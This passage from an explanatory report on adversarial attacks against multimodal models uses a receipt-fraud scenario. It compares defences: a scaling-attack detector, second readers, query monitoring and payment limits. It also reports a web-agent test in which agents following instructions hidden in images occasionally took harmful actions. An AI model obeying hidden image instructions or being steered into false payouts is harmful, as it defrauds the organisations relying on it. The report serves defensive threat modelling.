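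The researchers' own detector, ScaleGuard, compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions and rejects the image if text consistently appears only in the small ones. It reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 attack images and rejected none of 70 harmless ones. The researchers then retrained the image generator on eight images that had evaded the detector. On 40 new images, the attack succeeded in 42.5% of cases without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it.

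The informed attack got past the defence less often than the uninformed one. The image sets differ, which may explain part of the gap, but a real attacker would have noticed the lower success rate and gone back to the earlier images. One short round of retraining seems to have weakened the attack overall and improved its evasion only slightly, as the share of attack images that ScaleGuard rejected fell from 40% to 27.5%. The 15.0% figure is not evidence that ScaleGuard would withstand an attacker who kept trying. Zhao, Ji and colleagues call for repeated adaptive tests.

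### Filters, monitoring and limits on actions

A content filter is a separate program or model that looks for forbidden material in the image or the answer. It may catch a jailbreak, but a receipt for €91.80 contains nothing forbidden. The company would gain more from a second reading. It could have a conventional text-recognition program extract the total and send the claim to a clerk if the two totals differ. If each reader misread one perturbed receipt in a thousand, and the errors were independent, both would fail on one in a million. The true rate would probably be higher, because perturbations transfer between models and the errors are therefore unlikely to be independent. The second reader should also work from the full-size image, or at least resize it differently, because text that appears only when the image is shrunk would reach both readers if they used the same shrunken copy.

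A provider can monitor queries for long series of nearly identical images from the same customer. If it noticed such a series, it could cut short attacks like the one in *Chameleon* (2025), which revises a scaling attack after each response from the target. *Chameleon* reports a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that do not adjust. Monitoring offers no protection against attacks that, like VISTA, need almost no queries to the target. The expense department is in a weaker position than the provider because it can't see what the employee does on a private account.

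Limits on actions reduce the harm a model's errors can cause, but not how often it makes them. Trail of Bits considers such limits the strongest defence. The web-agent test by Zhao, Ji and colleagues shows why errors and their consequences should be measured separately. When an agent using Gemini 3 Flash visited pages containing the textured images, it reported the hidden instruction in 67.7% of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4.0%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30.3% and 3.7%. The baseline rates of harmful action were 2.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.7% for GPT-4o, so the attack accounts for only five or six additional harmful actions per agent across 300 pages. The test didn't compare agents with more and less authority, so it doesn't show whether the models' caution or the available tools kept the number low.

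The company already limits automatic payments in the expense system to €100. If it lowered the limit to €50, the employee could gain at most €8.20 on the €41.80 receipt, however effective the perturbation, but clerks would have to handle more of the honest claims. Unlike a filter, the limit doesn't need testing against more effective perturbations, provided that ordinary software enforces it and the model cannot change it.

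### When the provider updates the model

A provider may replace the model behind an expense system without changing anything else. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested their PRAF-Attack on two generations of commercial models from each of three companies. Like IAU-FOA, it uses public encoders to make a model describe one photograph as another, with a budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates on 1,000 image pairs at three similarity thresholds.

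| Model | Score of at least 0.5 | At least 0.7 | At least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 73.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3% | 49.0% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2% | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2% | 41.9% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5% | 49.6% | 30.7% |

PRAF-Attack worked less well on the newer OpenAI and Google models than on their predecessors, but better on the newer Claude model. With 1,000 pairs, the rise from 69.2% to 76.5% on Claude is unlikely to be due to chance. Five other attacks in the same study also worked better on Claude 4.7 than on its predecessor, so the rise is not specific to PRAF-Attack.

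The cause is unclear. Claude 4.7 accepts larger images than Claude 4.6, but these photographs measured only 224 × 224 pixels, so both models would have taken them at full size. Wang, Ma and colleagues do not say which model sizes of Claude 4.6 and 4.7 they tested, and the judge may also score a model differently if it describes pictures more fully. They cautiously conclude that an update does not guarantee better robustness. For the expense department, a test result applies only until the provider changes the model.

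The providers could repeat such tests at each release. Their system cards describe how they evaluated a new model, but no current card from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google is known to give a success rate for images perturbed within a stated budget. The companies may run such tests without publishing the results. To rely on a success rate, a customer would also need to know the budget, the attacker's knowledge and number of queries, and the exact model version.

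### Attacks outside the laboratory

Vassilev and colleagues describe two cases in which people deceived image-based systems for gain. In one, a commercial detector judged from images whether web pages were phishing pages, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords. The detector was uncertain about 4,600 pages and passed them to human analysts. Researchers who studied these pages found about 100 adversarial examples, roughly 2%. The attackers had made simple edits, such as cropping, masking or blurring parts of the image, without using optimisation.

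The 2% comes from a sample that contains only pages the detector could not classify confidently, so it is not the share of all phishing pages that use such tricks. A page that fooled the detector completely would have passed as genuine and never reached an analyst. If optimised perturbations worked better than cropping, they would be the most likely to be missing from the sample.

The other case concerns ID.me, a company that compares faces to verify people's identities for US government agencies. People trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently tried to pass the check with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, and one man used wigs. A mask or a wig is a physical attack. A deepfake or a picture of someone else can be a digital attack, but it replaces the whole image instead of changing it within a small ε.

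Both cases support Gilmer and colleagues' suspicion that real attackers use whatever is easiest. But they predate current multimodal models and involve systems that classify images or match faces. The laboratory attacks have also become easier, since anyone can download the surrogate encoders and Jia and colleagues have released their code. The documented cases justify spending more on detecting forgeries than on detecting perturbations, but attackers may still try perturbations, and an expense department that checks only a sample of claims might not notice one.

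### The completed threat model for the receipt system

A testable claim needs more detail than the sample claim at the start, which has one sentence each on the attacker's goal, capability, knowledge and access.

| Term | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | One named version of the model, with the company's prompt, image settings and defences as they stood on a stated date |
| Goal | The system automatically pays more than the printed total, up to €100 |
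| Starting image | A genuine receipt that the model reads correctly, which the employee picks from ten |
| Capability | The employee uploads a file in which each decoded pixel value differs by at most 8 out of 255 from the honest version; they cannot alter the prompt, the weights or stored data |
| Knowledge | The receipt, the expense rules, the model's name, the published resizing rules and the company's defences, but not the weights or the exact prompt |
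| Access | 20 claims a month, with only the payment visible, and up to 1,000 text-only queries per receipt on a private account |
| Human review | None before payment; an auditor checks a sample each quarter |
| Security claim | The attack succeeds on fewer than one submitted receipt in 1,000 |

The statement lets the employee choose among ten receipts because a test on randomly assigned receipts would understate the risk. It also assumes the employee knows the defences, because the company should not have to depend on keeping them secret.

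Testing this claim is expensive. If a tester makes 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below one in 1,000. If each attempt takes up to 1,000 queries, at an illustrative price of one US cent per query, the attempts could cost up to $30,000. Even then, the result covers only the attack methods the tester tried.

The following table sorts six ways of turning the €41.80 receipt into a payment of €91.80.

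| Attack | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noise within 8/255, computed on public encoders | Yes | It meets every term |
| A false total in lettering 8 levels darker than the page | Yes | It is within the size limit, although the model reads it as text |
| A false total in black letters that appear only when the image shrinks | No | Some pixel values change by far more than 8 |
| A perturbed receipt, printed and then photographed in the company's app | No | The employee does not set the pixel values |
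| A blue star that triggers a backdoor | No | It depends on someone having altered the training data |
| A forged receipt that shows €91.80 | No | The model reads the forged total correctly |

The four attacks out of scope would cost the company the same €50 as the two in scope, and each needs its own test or control. If the employee paid by card, the company can also check for all six by comparing the claim with the card statement, which shows a charge of €41.80 whatever the model outputs. It has no such record for cash payments.
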